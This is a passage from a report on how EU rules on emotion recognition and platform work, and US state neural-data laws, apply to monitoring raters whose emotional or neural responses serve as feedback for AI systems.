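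| An employer monitors stress in people who operate dangerous machines | Possibly allowed for safety |

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the amendments in force since 27 July 2026 leave the existing prohibitions, and therefore this ban, in place. The amendments postpone the duties for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists emotion recognition among those systems. A chatbot that reads its customers' emotions would fall into this high-risk category, and the Act's separate ban on harmful manipulation could also apply to it.

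Raters who find work through online platforms may have further protection. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) bars digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state". This wording could also cover mental workload or perceived errors. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It protects a rater only if the company that organises the work counts as a digital labour platform.

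### Neural-data laws in the United States

Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have laws on neural data, but Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* reports that Congress had not enacted a federal one as of 2026. *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (Mathews, 2025) notes that California's law covers employees' data, while Colorado's covers only data that someone uses or intends to use for identification. Colorado's law might therefore not cover a decoder that reads approval as feedback for an AI, since the decoder may not need to identify anyone.

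Connecticut's law covers EEG and other measurements of the central nervous system, but not sweating or heart rate. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *You Read My Mind*, companies there need opt-in consent to process neural data and must disclose whether they will use personal data to train large language models. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) describes bills in Illinois and Vermont that would also let individuals sue companies over violations.
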